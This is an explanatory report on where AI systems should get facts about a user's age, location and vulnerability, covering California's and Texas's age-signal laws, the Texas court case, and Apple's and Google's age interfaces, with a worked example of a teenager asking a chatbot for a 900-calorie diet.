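# Where an AI system should learn who its user is: operating systems, app stores, applications or model providers

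## The four layers and the jobs they can do

User context means the facts about a person that should change how an AI model responds to them. Age is the most familiar example. A model that can discuss alcohol or dieting freely with an adult may need to take more care with a child. Location matters because laws differ between places such as Texas and Germany. It also matters whether the person is in a crisis or only curious, since each needs a different reply. A language model receives only text, sometimes with images or sound, so it must either be given these facts or guess them. Several companies stand between the user and the model, and lawmakers, engineers and the companies themselves disagree about which company should find out who the user is.

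There is some evidence that answers given without knowledge of the user are less safe for vulnerable people. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) put questions about health and money to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and had OpenAI's o3 score the safety of each answer from 1 to 7. o3 scored the same answers both for a generic user and with a particular user's profile in view. With the profile in view, the score fell from 5 ("safe") to 3 ("somewhat unsafe") for highly vulnerable users, and held steady or rose a little for users with few vulnerabilities. The researchers did not check o3's scores against human experts, so the size of the drop is less reliable than its direction, which held for all three models and both subjects.

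Users can help by describing themselves in their questions, but this leaves much of the problem for someone else in the chain to solve. When the same researchers added up to five facts about the user to the question, the score for highly vulnerable users rose only to just under 4.

### The path of a message

Suppose someone types a question into an app on a phone. The phone's operating system controls the device and gives apps access to features such as the camera, location and account settings. The application developer (the company whose product the user has opened) receives the question, usually on its own server, and adds a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model reads before the user's first message. If the developer has no model of its own, its server sends the system prompt and the question to a model provider, the company that trains or hosts the model. The server does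 this through an application programming interface (API), which lets one piece of software call another. The model generates a reply. The provider may filter it, the developer's server may check or change it again, and the app displays the result.

The operating system, application and model provider lie on that route, but the app store was involved only earlier, when the user downloaded the app. Winecoff and Cooper (2026) point out in *Assigning Responsibility for Age Assurance* that a store is itself just an app, or sometimes a website, and that people can install software without one, with Apple's phones and tablets the main exception. Someone who opens a chatbot in a browser doesn't go through a store.

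One company can hold several layers. Google makes the Android operating system, runs the Play store, publishes the Gemini app and trains the Gemini models, so it holds all four when an Android user opens Gemini. OpenAI is both application developer and model provider when someone uses ChatGPT, but only model provider when another company's app calls its models. By contrast, Winecoff and Cooper describe devices where one company builds the hardware, another develops the operating system and a third runs the store. They criticize bills in New York and Illinois that put all three into a single category with identical duties, which leaves it unclear who should do what.

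### Age, jurisdiction and vulnerability

Age is the easiest of the three facts to establish. A birth date never changes, states record it on documents, and a correct check stays roughly right for months. But Rescorla, Arnao and Cooper (2026) note in *Age Assurance Online*, a technical assessment of age-checking systems, that many minors, the people the rules are about, have no government ID. They also note that a service with separate settings for, say, ages 13 to 15 must notice when a user grows out of that range. The service therefore has to store an approximate age or keep asking.

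Jurisdiction, meaning the legal territory whose rules apply to the user, can change when the user travels. A Texan driving licence doesn't show that its holder is in Berlin this week. Websites mostly infer location from the IP address, the numeric address of a device on the internet, and a virtual private network (VPN) can defeat this by substituting the address of a computer somewhere else. Rescorla and colleagues explain that mobile apps have a better option, because they can get the device's location from the device itself if the user permits it.

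Vulnerability is harder even to define. Kempermann and colleagues asked people with professional experience in healthcare or financial advice to invent client profiles, and told them to consider low income and debt, isolation, chronic illness, and poor access to resources, including weak technical skills. A highly vulnerable client had several of these at once, each making the others worse. Some of these facts last for years, but others can emerge during a conversation, as when a user who asked about a grocery budget mentions ten messages later that they have stopped eating. No public office certifies vulnerability, and a form the user filled in when setting up the phone will not record it.

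### Who does which job

The most useful vocabulary for dividing up the work comes from internet engineers. In October 2025 the Internet Architecture Board and the World Wide Web Consortium, two bodies that oversee technical standards for the internet and the web, held a workshop on age restrictions. Nottingham and Thomson (2026), in *Report from the IAB/W3C Workshop on Age-Based Restrictions on Content Access*, published the proceedings as RFC 9998. (RFCs are the document series in which internet standards appear, but this one is a record of discussion and sets no standard.) It names four roles:

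- The **verifier** determines whether a person falls into a given age range.
- The **policy selector** determines which rules apply to that person, given their jurisdiction, status or preferences.
- The **rater** determines whether some content or service needs an age restriction, and for which ages.
- The **enforcer** keeps people who have not satisfied the verifier away from whatever is restricted.

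Winecoff and Cooper divide the same work into three steps: assessing the user's age, signaling the result to whoever needs it, and enforcing the protections that follow. The verifier does the first and the enforcer does the last. The signal matters only when these are different parties, so a developer that does everything itself doesn't need one. The three steps leave out selecting the policy and rating the content, which somebody must do before enforcement can start.

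The roles grew out of slides by Julia Hanson of Apple. *Where Enforcement Happens* (Hanson, 2025) split responsibility into four questions: who is responsible for whether restricted content reaches the user, who decides that it is restricted, who verifies the user's age, and who determines the user's jurisdiction. Hanson's list had a "jurisdiction detector" where the RFC has a policy selector. The RFC's broader term suits AI models better because "status" can include facts unrelated to geography, such as vulnerability.

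The RFC describes two arrangements that assign the roles very differently. In the usual one on the web today, a site rates its own content, selects the policy, redirects the visitor's browser to a specialist company that checks the visitor's age, and then admits or blocks the visitor. With parental-control software, the verifier and policy selector are on the child's device, which also does the blocking, and the rating can come from the website, the device or both. "Which layer should hold the user's context?" is therefore at least four questions, and the operating system could be a good answer to one and a poor answer to another. Nottingham and Thomson note that laws tend to look for a single entity to hold responsible, which may explain why the public argument so often treats these as one question.

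Winecoff and Cooper would divide the job between two layers, at least where the aim is safer settings for young people rather than outright exclusion. If the law is to involve the device at all, they would have the operating system supply an age signal and leave enforcement and legal responsibility with the application developer. They reason that an operating system or app store can allow or block an app but cannot switch off just one feature inside it.

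This scheme's makers designed it for websites, and it fits language models less well. A film or web page can be rated before anyone sees it, but a model writes its reply only after someone asks, so the rating has to apply to the request or to the reply as the model produces it. Of the four layers, normally only the application developer and the model provider process that text. Enforcement also differs, because a website's gate can only admit or block a user, while a model can refuse, answer in part, ask a question back, or answer a 15-year-old differently from a 40-year-old.

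*Who Bears the Burden?* (Jackson, 2025) argues that only two places for enforcement fit the end-to-end principle, the internet design rule that functions belong at the ends of a connection and not in the network between them. These are the device that displays the content and the service that delivers it. But when an app rents its model from another company, the service is two companies, and the principle does not clearly settle which of them should be responsible for enforcement. The blog Educated Guesswork notes that a company running both an app and the server behind it can decide internally where to put the age logic, while a browser and a website belong to different companies and need an agreed protocol. An app developer and an outside model provider are in much the same position as the browser and the website. If the model is to act on the user's age, the developer has to send that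 age in a form the model can use.

### Ways of learning an age

"Age assurance" covers any method of learning a person's age or age range, and the methods differ a good deal in what they rest on. In the RFC's definitions, age verification gives high assurance, usually from an official document or a digital credential that a government has issued. Age estimation is statistical: software examines physical or behavioral characteristics, most often a face, and produces a probable age. Age inference works from records. If an email address was already in use many years ago, for example, its owner is probably an adult. (The name is unlucky, since engineers also use "inference" for the ordinary running of an AI model.)

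Self-declaration, in which the user or a parent states an age and nobody checks it, is the oldest and weakest method. But the alternatives are much more limited for users under 18. A 15-year-old may have no ID to verify and few records from which to infer an age. Rescorla and colleagues conclude that for thresholds under 18, a parent's consent or declaration will often be the most practical option.

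The method and the layer are separate choices. An operating system can ask for a birth date or scan an ID, and so can an app. The developer often hires a specialist for the check. The app collects a selfie or a document, and the specialist evaluates it and returns only the result. A model provider that guesses age from a conversation is doing estimation by the RFC's definition, because it relies on behavior. Guessing from how long the account has existed is closer to inference.

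### A request for a 900-calorie diet

For example, a 15-year-old in California asks the chat assistant in a calorie-tracking app for a diet of 900 calories a day, without mentioning their age. The app's developer does not own a model, so it sends the request to another company's model.

The number is very low. A table from the FDA, the US food and drug regulator, gives 1,800 calories a day for a sedentary 15-year-old, the lowest of its three figures for that age. The number is low for adults too, since the range for sedentary women in Merck Manuals' *Estimated Number of Calories Needed Based on Age, Sex, and Activity Level* starts at 1,600. So a careful model should hesitate whoever is asking. The potential harm is greater for a 15-year-old, who is still growing. *Artificial intelligence diet plans underestimate nutrient intake compared to dietitians in adolescents* (Bilen, Kalkan and Yılmaz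 Önal, 2026) also points out that very restrictive eating at that age carries a risk of eating disorders.

One experiment suggests that giving a chatbot the user's age as context does not ensure a suitable answer. Researchers asked five chatbots for weight-loss plans for four invented 15-year-olds, all overweight or obese, and stated the age in every request. The plans averaged about 695 calories a day less than a dietitian's, even though the dietitian had already cut some 500 calories for the obese profiles. These were 2025 models, and newer ones may do better.

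Developers also can't count on the model to ask who the user is. Sheen, Mullarkey and colleagues (2025), in *How do Artificial Intelligence chatbots respond to questions from adolescent personas*, ran scripted conversations about weight and eating with ChatGPT and Claude in the winter of 2023–24, posing as children of 10 and 15. The chatbots discouraged drastic dieting and sometimes cited the child's age, which the script had given them, but they gave advice without asking for more about the person. Those models are now old, but the study shows the default a developer gets when nobody has designed for anything else.

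At the moment the user presses send, the information in the chain looks roughly like this:

| Layer | Age | Location | Signs of vulnerability | The request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating system | An age or birth date, if the user or a parent entered one | Available from the device | Which apps are on the phone | Not part of the account record that holds the age |
| App store | Whatever the store account records | Country of the account | The download of a calorie tracker | No |
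| Application | An age from the sign-up form, or an age signal from another layer | IP address; device location with permission | Weight, target weight, logged meals | Yes |
| Model provider | Only what the developer or user writes into the text | Only what the developer or user writes into the text | Only what the messages contain | Yes, as the developer sends it |

The first row will soon contain more information in California. From January 2027, the state's age-signal law, as it appears on GovBuddy's *AB 1856* (2026) page, requires operating systems to ask for an age at account setup. It would place this user in the 13 to 15 bracket.

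The model provider, in the last row, receives less information about the user than some people may assume. The sample request in OpenAI's *Safety best practices* contains a key that identifies the developer's account, the name of the model, the messages, a cap on the length of the reply and a "safety identifier" for the user. It has no field for age or location. The identifier is optional, and OpenAI advises developers to create it by hashing a username or email address, which turns it into a scrambled string, so that OpenAI receives no identifying information. OpenAI uses the identifier to trace abuse and can tell from it that two requests came from the same person, but it can't tell how old that person is.

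Only the calorie app could combine the user's age, which the operating system may hold, with the question, which reaches the model provider without the age. This depends on the app's developer requesting the age and using it. The developer could take the age bracket from the operating system, select the rules for a minor in California, and write into the system prompt that the model should not produce diets this restrictive for this user. The operating system would then be the verifier, the developer would be the policy selector and the rater, and the model would do most of the enforcing. If the developer does none of this, all these jobs fall to the model provider, which has only a one-line request for a diet to work from.

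## Operating systems: an age bracket set on the device

From January 1, 2027, California's Digital Age Assurance Act will require companies such as Apple and Microsoft to ask for an age when someone sets up a device, and to give apps an age bracket on request. The legislature passed the Act as AB 1043 in 2025 and amended it with AB 1856, which the governor approved on September 10, 2026, according to GovBuddy. Much of the commentary describes drafts that differ from the final law. CalMatters (2026), a California news organization, has the enacted text in its legislative database.

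### From account setup to the app

During account setup, the operating system must show a screen where the account holder enters the birth date, the age or both of the device's primary user. The Act defines an account holder as an adult, or as the parent or guardian of a user under 18, so a 15-year-old with a new phone is supposed to have a parent or guardian answer for them. But the Act does not require the operating system's maker to check the answer or who gives it, so the age used across the whole device is self-declared.

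The operating system turns this age into one of four brackets: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or 18 and over. The company must identify "at a minimum" which of these applies, which seems to allow narrower ranges, but it must also send only the minimum information needed to comply, which largely prevents them. According to the California Legislature's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025), the Senate changed the brackets to match those in the California Consumer Privacy Act, the state's general law on personal data. The same amendments removed provisions on parental controls.

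An app's developer must request the bracket from the operating system or the app store when the user downloads the app and launches it. The Act requires the operating system to provide it through a "reasonably consistent real-time" interface. App stores must also request the bracket and pass it to any developer that asks. Developers need not repeat the request at every login. They may ask again periodically, but the Act sets no schedule, so an app could go on treating a user as 15 well after their sixteenth birthday.

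A company may request the signal only if this Act or another law requires it to. The outside model provider behind the calorie-tracking app has no app of its own on the phone, so the Act doesn't require it to request the bracket, and it may not do so unless another law requires it to. It can learn the bracket only through the app's developer, and the Act limits what the developer may pass on.

The developer must treat the bracket as the primary indicator of the user's age, unless it already has "clear and convincing" information that the age is different. One example is the age a parent has given for a child's profile within a family account. Streaming services opposed AB 1043 because they already used profiles to suit each viewer's age, according to *California Takes Action on Youth Online Safety*, a guide by the law firm Kelley Drye. The Act does not settle whether a remark in a chat, such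 as "I'm in ninth grade", would also count as clear and convincing. A developer that doubts the bracket cannot ask the user to correct it, because the Act forbids companies from prompting users to change their age information.

If someone completed account setup on a device before January 1, 2027, the operating system's maker has until July 1, 2027 to provide a screen for entering the age, so many developers' requests for an age signal may return no age in the first half of that year. This screen need only *allow* the account holder to enter an age, whereas the screen on new devices must *require* one. If the owner ignores it, the operating system may still have no age to report. July 1 is also the deadline for developers to request a signal for apps that people downloaded before 2027, provided the developer has updated the app since the start of 2026.

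A bill in Congress would take a similar approach nationally. Foundation for Freedom Online's *How Well Does the Senate’s Age Verification Bill Protect Anonymity?* (2026) describes S. 5090, which two Democratic and two Republican senators introduced on July 22. The bill would move age checks from individual websites to the operating system and bar companies from selling the age data or using it for targeted advertising.

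### Whose age the bracket describes

The bracket is based on what someone entered about the device's primary user at setup. The blogger giovanh (2026), in *OS-Level Age Attestation is the Good One*, calls this kind of arrangement a trust-based system. Many websites already work this way when they ask visitors for a birth date. The two differ mainly in when the age is given and who gives it. A parent setting up a child's phone enters the age once, before the child is trying to get into a particular app, whereas a child filling in a sign-up form enters it when a false answer is most useful.

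This works best when one person uses one device. If the 15-year-old borrows their mother's tablet, the calorie app receives "18 or over", even though the mother entered nothing false. A family computer may have four regular users, but the Act refers only to its primary user. Legislators evidently saw the problem, because the Act imposes no liability that arises from someone other than the primary user using a shared device. That protects the companies, but the model still answers the child as if they were an adult.

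Most browser use is outside the system as well. Earlier versions of AB 1856 would have extended the signal to browser makers and website operators, according to legislative summaries reproduced by CalMatters. In May 2026 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, warned in *One Step Forward, Two Steps Back* that this plan would require all browsers and websites to request and collect ages, harming users' speech, privacy and security. The final version names only app stores and app developers as recipients.

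This is a large gap for AI models, because many people use chatbots through a website. A browser is an app, so its developer ordinarily has to request the bracket, but the Act does not require the developer to pass it on to the websites a user visits. A chatbot's website therefore does not get the bracket from the device. However, if a company has already received a user's bracket through its app, the law treats it as knowing that user's age range when they log in to its website from the same device.

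### Apple's Declared Age Range

Apple already has a working interface of this kind, Declared Age Range, which shipped with iOS 26 in September 2025 (PPC Land, *Declared Age Range*, a trade-press guide). Apple had explained its preference for declared ages in a white paper earlier that year. It objected that checking everyone's age centrally would force all users to hand over documents such as a passport, although only a fraction of apps need to know their ages (passage in MacRumors, *Apple Overhauls Child Account Setup and Adds New Age Assurance Features*, 2025).

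Declared Age Range lets the developer choose the age boundaries. Apple's *Deliver age-appropriate experiences in your app*, a talk for developers, explains that an app can name up to three ages in a request. These divide users into four ranges, each of which must span at least two years. The calorie app might name 13, 16 and 18. For the 15-year-old, it would receive a lower bound of 13 and an upper bound of 15, but no birth date. The lowest range has no lower bound, and the highest has no upper bound. The interface does not accept boundaries above the local age of adulthood, so an app cannot use it to tell a 25-year-old from a 60-year-old. For minors, the interface also reports certain parental controls, such as whether a parent has limited whom the child can communicate with.

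The parent has the main say over sharing. For a child in a Family Sharing group, which links the Apple accounts of a household, a parent, guardian or the group's organizer picks one of three settings:

- **Always** gives the app the range it requests, and notifies the user if this reveals something new.
- **Ask First** shows a prompt, and the child decides whether to share.
- **Never** declines every request without showing anything on the screen.

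When a user's age range isn't shared, the app can't tell whether the user is an adult who values privacy or a 12-year-old whose parent chose Never, so the developer has to pick a default. In Apple's demonstration, a photo-sharing button stays off until the app learns that the user is at least 16. A cautious AI developer could similarly have the model answer as it would for a minor until the app receives an adult age range, but adults who decline to share theirs would then get the restricted version.

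Apple labels the age range to show where the age came from. The label is "guardianDeclared" for all children and for teenagers in a family group, and "selfDeclared" for other teenagers and adults. PPC Land reports that iOS 26.2 added labels for ages confirmed with a payment method, a government ID or by other means, but Apple returns these only in certain regions. Elsewhere, a 14-year-old who typed in an adult birth date gets the same range and label as a real adult. Apple's developer documentation, *Declared Age Range*, warns that the data rests on what users or their guardians declare and leaves legal compliance to the developer.

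These labels would be useful to an AI developer, who might relax a model's caution for an ID-checked adult but not for a self-declared one. California's Act requires only the age bracket, not a label showing how the age was established. Its rule that companies send only the minimum necessary information may even discourage them from adding a label.

Apple also deliberately delays updates to the range, because an app that could check every day would learn the user's birthday from the day the range changed. It keeps returning the old range until the anniversary of the first response. A child who shares a range in March and turns 13 in April still appears as "12 or under" until the following March, unless someone clears the stored answer in the settings. This errs on the side of caution, since the app treats the child as younger than they are. But a delay of up to a year is hard to reconcile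 with California's requirement for a real-time interface that identifies the user's bracket.

The basic interface works worldwide on Apple's version 26 systems for phones, tablets and Macs. Sharing is voluntary in most regions, according to Apple's *Design safe and age‑appropriate experiences for your apps and games*, but where the law requires it, developers also receive an age category and, in some cases, the method used to determine it. PPC Land lists Texas, Utah, Louisiana, Brazil, Australia and Singapore as regulated. In these places, the system can replace the developer's age boundaries with those set by local law, and users may be unable to decline to share.

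Developers have found the regulated version less predictable than this suggests. In *Age assurance in Texas*, a post on Apple's forum, a developer reported that some Texan users could still refuse to share an age range, either at the prompt or later in the settings, even though the interface showed that the law required one. In another thread, *isEligibleForAgeFeatures and different legal requirements for different regions*, Pinkney explained for Apple that the interface might list no required features for a user who is covered by a newer law. The developer must still comply with that law.

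In the forum thread *Declared Age Range API*, Apple says that the Texas obligations apply only to iPhone and iPad apps, and PPC Land notes that the interface reports no age obligations on macOS. California's Act covers computers as well as phones, so Apple will have to do more on the Mac than it has done for Texas. It will also have to deal with the Never setting, because the Act entitles a developer to a bracket and gives the user no way to refuse.

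### Windows and Linux

Windows has had a simpler age interface for longer. Microsoft's *UserAgeConsentGroup Enum* documents a Windows 11 feature that lets an app check whether the user is a child, a minor or an adult. These three groups cannot express California's four brackets, which separate 15-year-olds from 16-year-olds, so Microsoft will need to extend this interface or supply another. The more visible age checks it introduced in 2026 apply to adult-rated items in its online stores.

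Linux posed a different problem for legislators. Volunteers assemble many of its versions, called distributions. Their licenses let anyone copy, alter and redistribute the software, so even if a project added an age screen, another programmer could remove it and lawfully distribute the result. Some distributions have no company that could run a compliance program or pay a penalty.

CyberInsider (2026) reports that concerns from Linux developers and the Electronic Frontier Foundation led Assemblymember Buffy Wicks, the original Act's author, to introduce an amending bill, AB 1856, in February 2026. It passed the Senate 39–0 and the Assembly 69–0 in August. The amended Act's definition of an operating system provider now excludes anyone who distributes an operating system or application under terms that let recipients "copy, redistribute, and modify the software".

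This wording does not mention Linux or any particular license. CyberInsider reads it as exempting Debian, Fedora, Ubuntu and Arch Linux, as well as GrapheneOS, a privacy-focused phone system. It is less clear whether the exemption covers products that combine open-source and proprietary software, such as SteamOS, which the games company Valve builds on Arch Linux. A separate change excludes software components that a store does not offer as stand-alone apps, which probably exempts the thousands of small code libraries that Linux users install through package managers.

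The exemption solves the projects' problem but creates one for app developers. A chat app on Ubuntu may have no age signal to request from the operating system, and the Act has no rule for how a model should treat a user whose age bracket is missing. If developers restrict everyone without a bracket, adults who use open systems will get the children's version of the product.

### The Internet Architecture Board's case for the device

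In August 2026, the Internet Architecture Board, which co-hosted the 2025 workshop on age restrictions, took its first formal position on age assurance. The Board considers mechanisms built into the user's own device the most promising approach, given the current state of the technology. iTnews' *Internet Architecture Board says service-level age checks 'will fail'* gives the position's main points.

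Much of its argument is about the problems caused by making each service check ages. Sites, or the specialist companies they hire, collect sensitive data about everyone, which attracts thieves. If a government wants to block services that refuse to check, somebody has to see which services people visit, and that creates pressure to weaken encryption. Young people who get around the checks may turn to free VPNs of unknown origin or unofficial apps, which carry their own security risks. A device, by contrast, could in principle confirm that a user is old enough without identifying them to every site or letting sites link their visits.

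The evidence that service-level checks fail is more mixed than the Board implies. iTnews cites Australia, where the online safety regulator found children aged 10 to 15 using social media as often as they had before the country banned under-16s from it in December 2025. That is a poor result for the ban, but it does not show that a device-based system would have done better, because Apple and Google both offer their age signals in Australia.

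The companies that sell age checks disagree with the Board. Their trade body, AVPA, argues that checks should happen at the point of access to restricted material. It compares an age check at installation to checking people's identity when they decide to join the building industry instead of at the gate of the construction site. It adds that app-store checks fail for browsers and shared devices, a criticism that also applies to California's device signal. Its best evidence comes from the UK, where 64 of the 100 most popular pornography services had age checks by June 2026, up from 41 the previous August. These figures show that large services can comply, but they don't measure how many minors the checks kept out.

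AVPA also disputes that service-level checks require people to show a document to every site, since a provider could check someone once and issue an anonymous, reusable proof. *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (Lueks, Dreyer and colleagues, 2026) treats such credential-based systems as a separate architecture from both online and device-based checks. The Board's complaint about sites collecting documents is much weaker against these systems. Its worry about a few specialist firms holding everyone's data still applies if the firm that issues the proof keeps the records.

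Device-based checks concentrate power in a different set of companies. Apple and Google supply the operating systems of nearly all smartphones, so their design choices limit every app. Apple requires each age range to span at least two years and lets developers set only three boundaries. A developer with good reason to make a model behave differently at 13, 14 and 15 could not do so with Apple's signal, because that would require a range containing only 14-year-olds. Apple and Google also compete with the developers who depend on them. Google's Gemini, for example, competes with other companies' chat apps on Android.

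California's Act requires operating system providers and stores to impose at least the same restrictions and obligations on their own apps as on other companies' apps. It also bars them from competing against another company with data they collected from it while complying with the Act. These rules would stop Google from exempting Gemini, but they wouldn't help a new operating system get apps to accept its signal.

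To counter the concentration of power, the Board says governments should require open, interoperable interfaces, so that no vendor becomes indispensable. It also says they should specify outcomes instead of particular technologies, so that better mechanisms can replace today's. With a common interface, the calorie app could make the same request on an iPhone, a Windows laptop or a Debian machine, and a small operating system could answer it as well as a large one. iTnews notes that Apple's and Google's current interfaces are not open standards.

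How well this would work depends on whether the age is self-declared or verified. Accepting a self-declared age from any operating system adds little risk, because the user could have typed a false age on an iPhone anyway. Verified ages are harder, because someone who can modify their operating system can make it report that they passed an ID check as an adult. A careful app would therefore accept verified ages only from systems it trusted, which would make the large vendors indispensable again. An independent issuer could avoid this by cryptographically signing the proof of age, so that the app would not have to trust the operating system. California has chosen the easier case, a self-declared age, but has not required a common interface. Apple and Microsoft can each design their own, and a developer whose app runs on both companies' systems will probably have to support two.

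## App stores: checking age before download

Since June 2026, Texas has required app stores to verify the age of each person who opens an account, and a typed birth date is not enough. Stores must also get a parent's consent before a minor downloads an app.

An app store differs from an operating system mainly in when it acts. An operating system runs whenever an app does, and every app depends on it. A store distributes apps, so it has the most control at download, when it can withhold the app altogether. After that, it doesn't see the user's exchanges with the app. Like California, Texas requires stores to send developers an age signal. Texas also requires them to do what Winecoff and Cooper call gatekeeping, which means stopping a user from getting an app.

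### What Texas requires

The Texas Legislature's *App Store Accountability Act* (2025), also known as SB 2420, covers any service that distributes apps to phones or tablets. When someone in Texas creates an account, the store must use a "commercially reasonable" method to verify which of four age brackets they belong to. The brackets are the same as California's. The Act does not define "commercially reasonable", but it protects a store that applies widely adopted industry standards consistently and in good faith.

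The store must link a minor's account to the account of a parent or guardian. It must verify that this person is an adult and has legal authority to make decisions for the child. Verifying legal authority is much harder, since a driving licence shows the holder's age but not whose parent they are. The parent must then approve every app the child downloads or buys and every purchase inside an app. The law bars the store from accepting one approval for several downloads. With each request, the parent is supposed to see the app's age rating, the content that led to that rating, and what the app does with personal data.

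The store must also let the developer see the user's age bracket and whether a parent has consented. The developer may use this information only to apply age-related protections, comply with the law, or set safety features and defaults. It must delete the personal data once it has verified the bracket and the consent, and must not disclose the data to others.

These limits are awkward for an app that uses another company's model. The calorie app's developer needs to know whether the user is a minor each time they send a message, so it will probably have to ask the store repeatedly or save only a setting such as "restricted mode". Telling the model provider that a particular user is between 13 and 15 might count as disclosure. Sending only an instruction to avoid very restrictive diets, without the age, seems safer.

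Many children will not go through the check for years, because the Act requires age verification when someone "creates an account" and does not mention existing accounts. According to Google's *Use Play Age Signals API (beta)*, the company began returning age signals under the Texas law for eligible users who created their accounts after May 28, 2026. A 15-year-old who has had a Google account since 2024 is not in that group.

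Some apps don't need a parent's consent. These include apps that connect users to emergency services or a crisis hotline, provided they work without an account, collect only the data they need, and are backed by a public body, nonprofit or authorized emergency provider. A commercial chatbot would not normally qualify, even if a distressed teenager might turn to it.

Utah enacted its own App Store Accountability Act, SB 142, before Texas did, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *Texas is Second State (After Utah) to Enact “App Store Accountability Act”*. Cobler and Nguyen (2026), in *Supreme Court lets Texas app age verification law stay in effect*, describe Utah's and Louisiana's laws as similar to Texas's. Neither of those two laws had taken effect by early July 2026, so Texas's law has been the first to face a real test in court.

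### The court case

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, sued Texas on October 16, 2025. Students Engaged in Advancing Texas, an advocacy group, sued separately that month. The National Law Review reports that federal judge Robert Pitman blocked the law on December 23, just over a week before it was due to take effect, and that Texas appealed the same day.

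On May 28, 2026, the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, lifted the block in a two-paragraph order that gave no reasons (Bloomberg Law, *Fifth Circuit Lifts Block on Texas Age Requirements for Apps*, 2026). Goldman, who opposes all laws that require online age checks, objected that an unexplained order is almost impossible to appeal (*Fifth Circuit Keeps Doing Fifth Circuit Things*, 2026). The court gave its reasons on June 4 in a longer order, which lets Texas enforce the law while the appeal continues. Apple started checking ages in Texas that day, when the law took effect (Washenko, *Apple begins requiring age verification for App Store use in Texas*, 2026).

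The challengers then asked the Supreme Court to restore the block. Justice Samuel Alito refused on July 6 in two one-sentence orders, according to ABC News' *Supreme Court won't block state from enforcing age verification law* (2026). This left the law in force without settling whether it is constitutional. In August, the Fifth Circuit held a hearing on whether Pitman was right to block the law (CCIA, 2026).

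On October 28, the full Fifth Circuit agreed to rehear *Computer & Communications Industry Association v. Paxton* (2026), a related case about a different Texas law on minors online. The order also vacated the opinion that three of the court's judges had issued in July.

### Bookstore or liquor store

The free-speech dispute is largely about what kind of shop an app store resembles. Pitman compared the Act to a law requiring every bookstore to check customers' ages at the door and get a parent's consent before a minor could enter and again before the minor could buy a book. ITIF argues in its *Amicus Brief to the Supreme Court of the United States* (2026) that apps are now the main way many Americans reach protected speech online, and that the Act regulates stores based on content. On this view, courts should apply strict scrutiny, which requires the state to show that no less restrictive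 law would achieve its aim.

The Texas Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2025) compares app stores to shops that must check a customer's age before selling alcohol or cigarettes. In court, the state argued that parents should be able to review the commercial transactions that app stores and developers offer their children, according to MediaPost's *Texas Urges Court To Uphold Law Restricting App Downloads* (2026).

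In its June 4 order in *Students Engaged in Advancing Texas v. Paxton* (2026), the Fifth Circuit appeals court largely agreed with Texas. It treated an app listing as an offer of a commercial transaction, even when the app is free, because users give their data in exchange. Texas therefore needs only a "reasonable fit" between the law and an important interest such as protecting children. The court also said that Pitman should not have blocked the law for everyone, since any relief should cover only the challengers and CCIA's identified members. But this was a prediction about who would probably win, and one of the three judges, Catharina Haynes, joined only the sentence granting Texas's request.

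Neither comparison fits well. A liquor store checks only people who want liquor, while Texas requires a check on everyone who opens an account, including an adult who wants a Bible app. But a child who downloads an app often accepts terms of service that let the seller collect their data, which doesn't usually happen when a child buys a book. The court's reasoning is about the transaction, and this matters for AI. A law restricting what a chatbot could say to a 15-year-old would regulate the conversation itself, so Texas could not defend it as easily on these grounds.

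### Google's Play Age Signals

Google passes the age to developers through an interface called Play Age Signals. An app can use it whenever it runs, so Google's store can also send signals after the download, much as Apple's operating system does. Google's *Understand age signals responses* lists lower and upper age bounds and a source for the age. The default ranges match California's four brackets. A developer can choose its own boundaries within the same limits Apple sets, but can change them only once a year.

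Google sorts the sources into four tiers:

- **Tier A:** the user gave Google the age, and Google may or may not have confirmed it.
- **Tier B:** a parent or guardian manages the age.
- **Tier C:** Google assessed the age from a credit card, email address, selfie, government ID or tax ID.
- **Tier D:** Google checked a government ID together with a selfie, or checked a digital ID.

Tiers C and D appear only where the law requires age verification, as in Texas. Elsewhere, an adult with a verified digital ID and someone who typed in a birth date both get tier A, so a developer can't tell them apart, as with Apple's labels.

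The other fields concern parental approval. They show whether and when a parent approved the latest significant change to the app, and they include an identifier for a supervised child's copy of the app. Google's *Review revoked app approvals* explains that a parent can later withdraw approval, which stops the child from using the app, and that Google then notifies the developer.

Google's *Request age signals* describes two situations in which the interface returns no age. In the first, the user or a parent has declined to share it, as they may wherever sharing is voluntary. In the second, the user hasn't completed verification in a place that requires it, and the app has to send them to the Play store to do so. As on Apple's devices, a missing age doesn't show that the user is a child. Google's sample code gives a verified adult as an example of someone who isn't sharing an age.

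### One rating for every conversation

Under the Texas Act, the developer assigns each app an age rating. This works reasonably well for a puzzle game, because the developer knows what is in it, but a general chatbot has no fixed contents. In a single session, it can help with algebra homework and then, if its developer and model provider allow it, take part in sexual role-play. The user downloads nothing between the two requests, so the store has no second chance to intervene.

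Any rating the developer chooses will be wrong for part of the session. A 15-year-old may lose a useful tutor if the chatbot is rated for adults, while a parent who approves the tutor under a rating of 13 and up also allows everything else the model will do. Winecoff and Cooper make the same point about ordinary apps, where a family may want to keep messages between relatives or schoolwork tools but switch off other features.

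In its order, the Fifth Circuit quoted child-safety groups who wrote that chatbots had encouraged children toward self-harm, "often inside apps that app stores present as appropriate and safe". The court used this to support the law, taking it as a sign that parents need accurate ratings and a say over downloads. The groups' account is also a reason to doubt that one rating can describe a chatbot, even if the developer assigns it honestly.

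If the teenager with the calorie app lived in Texas and had a new account, a parent would receive a request to approve the download. The parent might see a rating of 13 and up, decide that logging meals is harmless, and approve it. That approval would not determine how the assistant responds if the teenager asks some months later for a diet of 900 calories a day.

Developers can separate adult features from the rest of an app so that the store can block only those features. The Act requires a separate rating and separate consent for each purchase inside an app, so if a company sold adult role-play as a paid extra, the store could withhold it from minors and still offer them the tutor. The company could also publish the tutor and the role-play companion as two apps. Either way, it would still have to keep the tutor from drifting into role-play, because the store can't detect that.

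Updates to the model are another weak point. Developers must notify the store before a significant change, and the store must then get the parent's consent again. The Fifth Circuit reads a "material change" as one that could influence whether a parent lets a child keep using the app. A new companion mode would surely qualify. However, the Act ties the duty to changes in the app's terms of service or privacy policy. A model provider can replace the model behind an app without changing either document, so parents may not be told even if the new model answers teenagers quite differently.

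Checking age at the store works better when every use of an app calls for the same decision. An app that offers only sexual role-play has no content suitable for a 15-year-old, so blocking the whole app is right. The store is also a good place to collect parental consent. A parent's account linked to the child's can serve hundreds of apps, whereas without it each developer would have to find the parent and verify the relationship separately.

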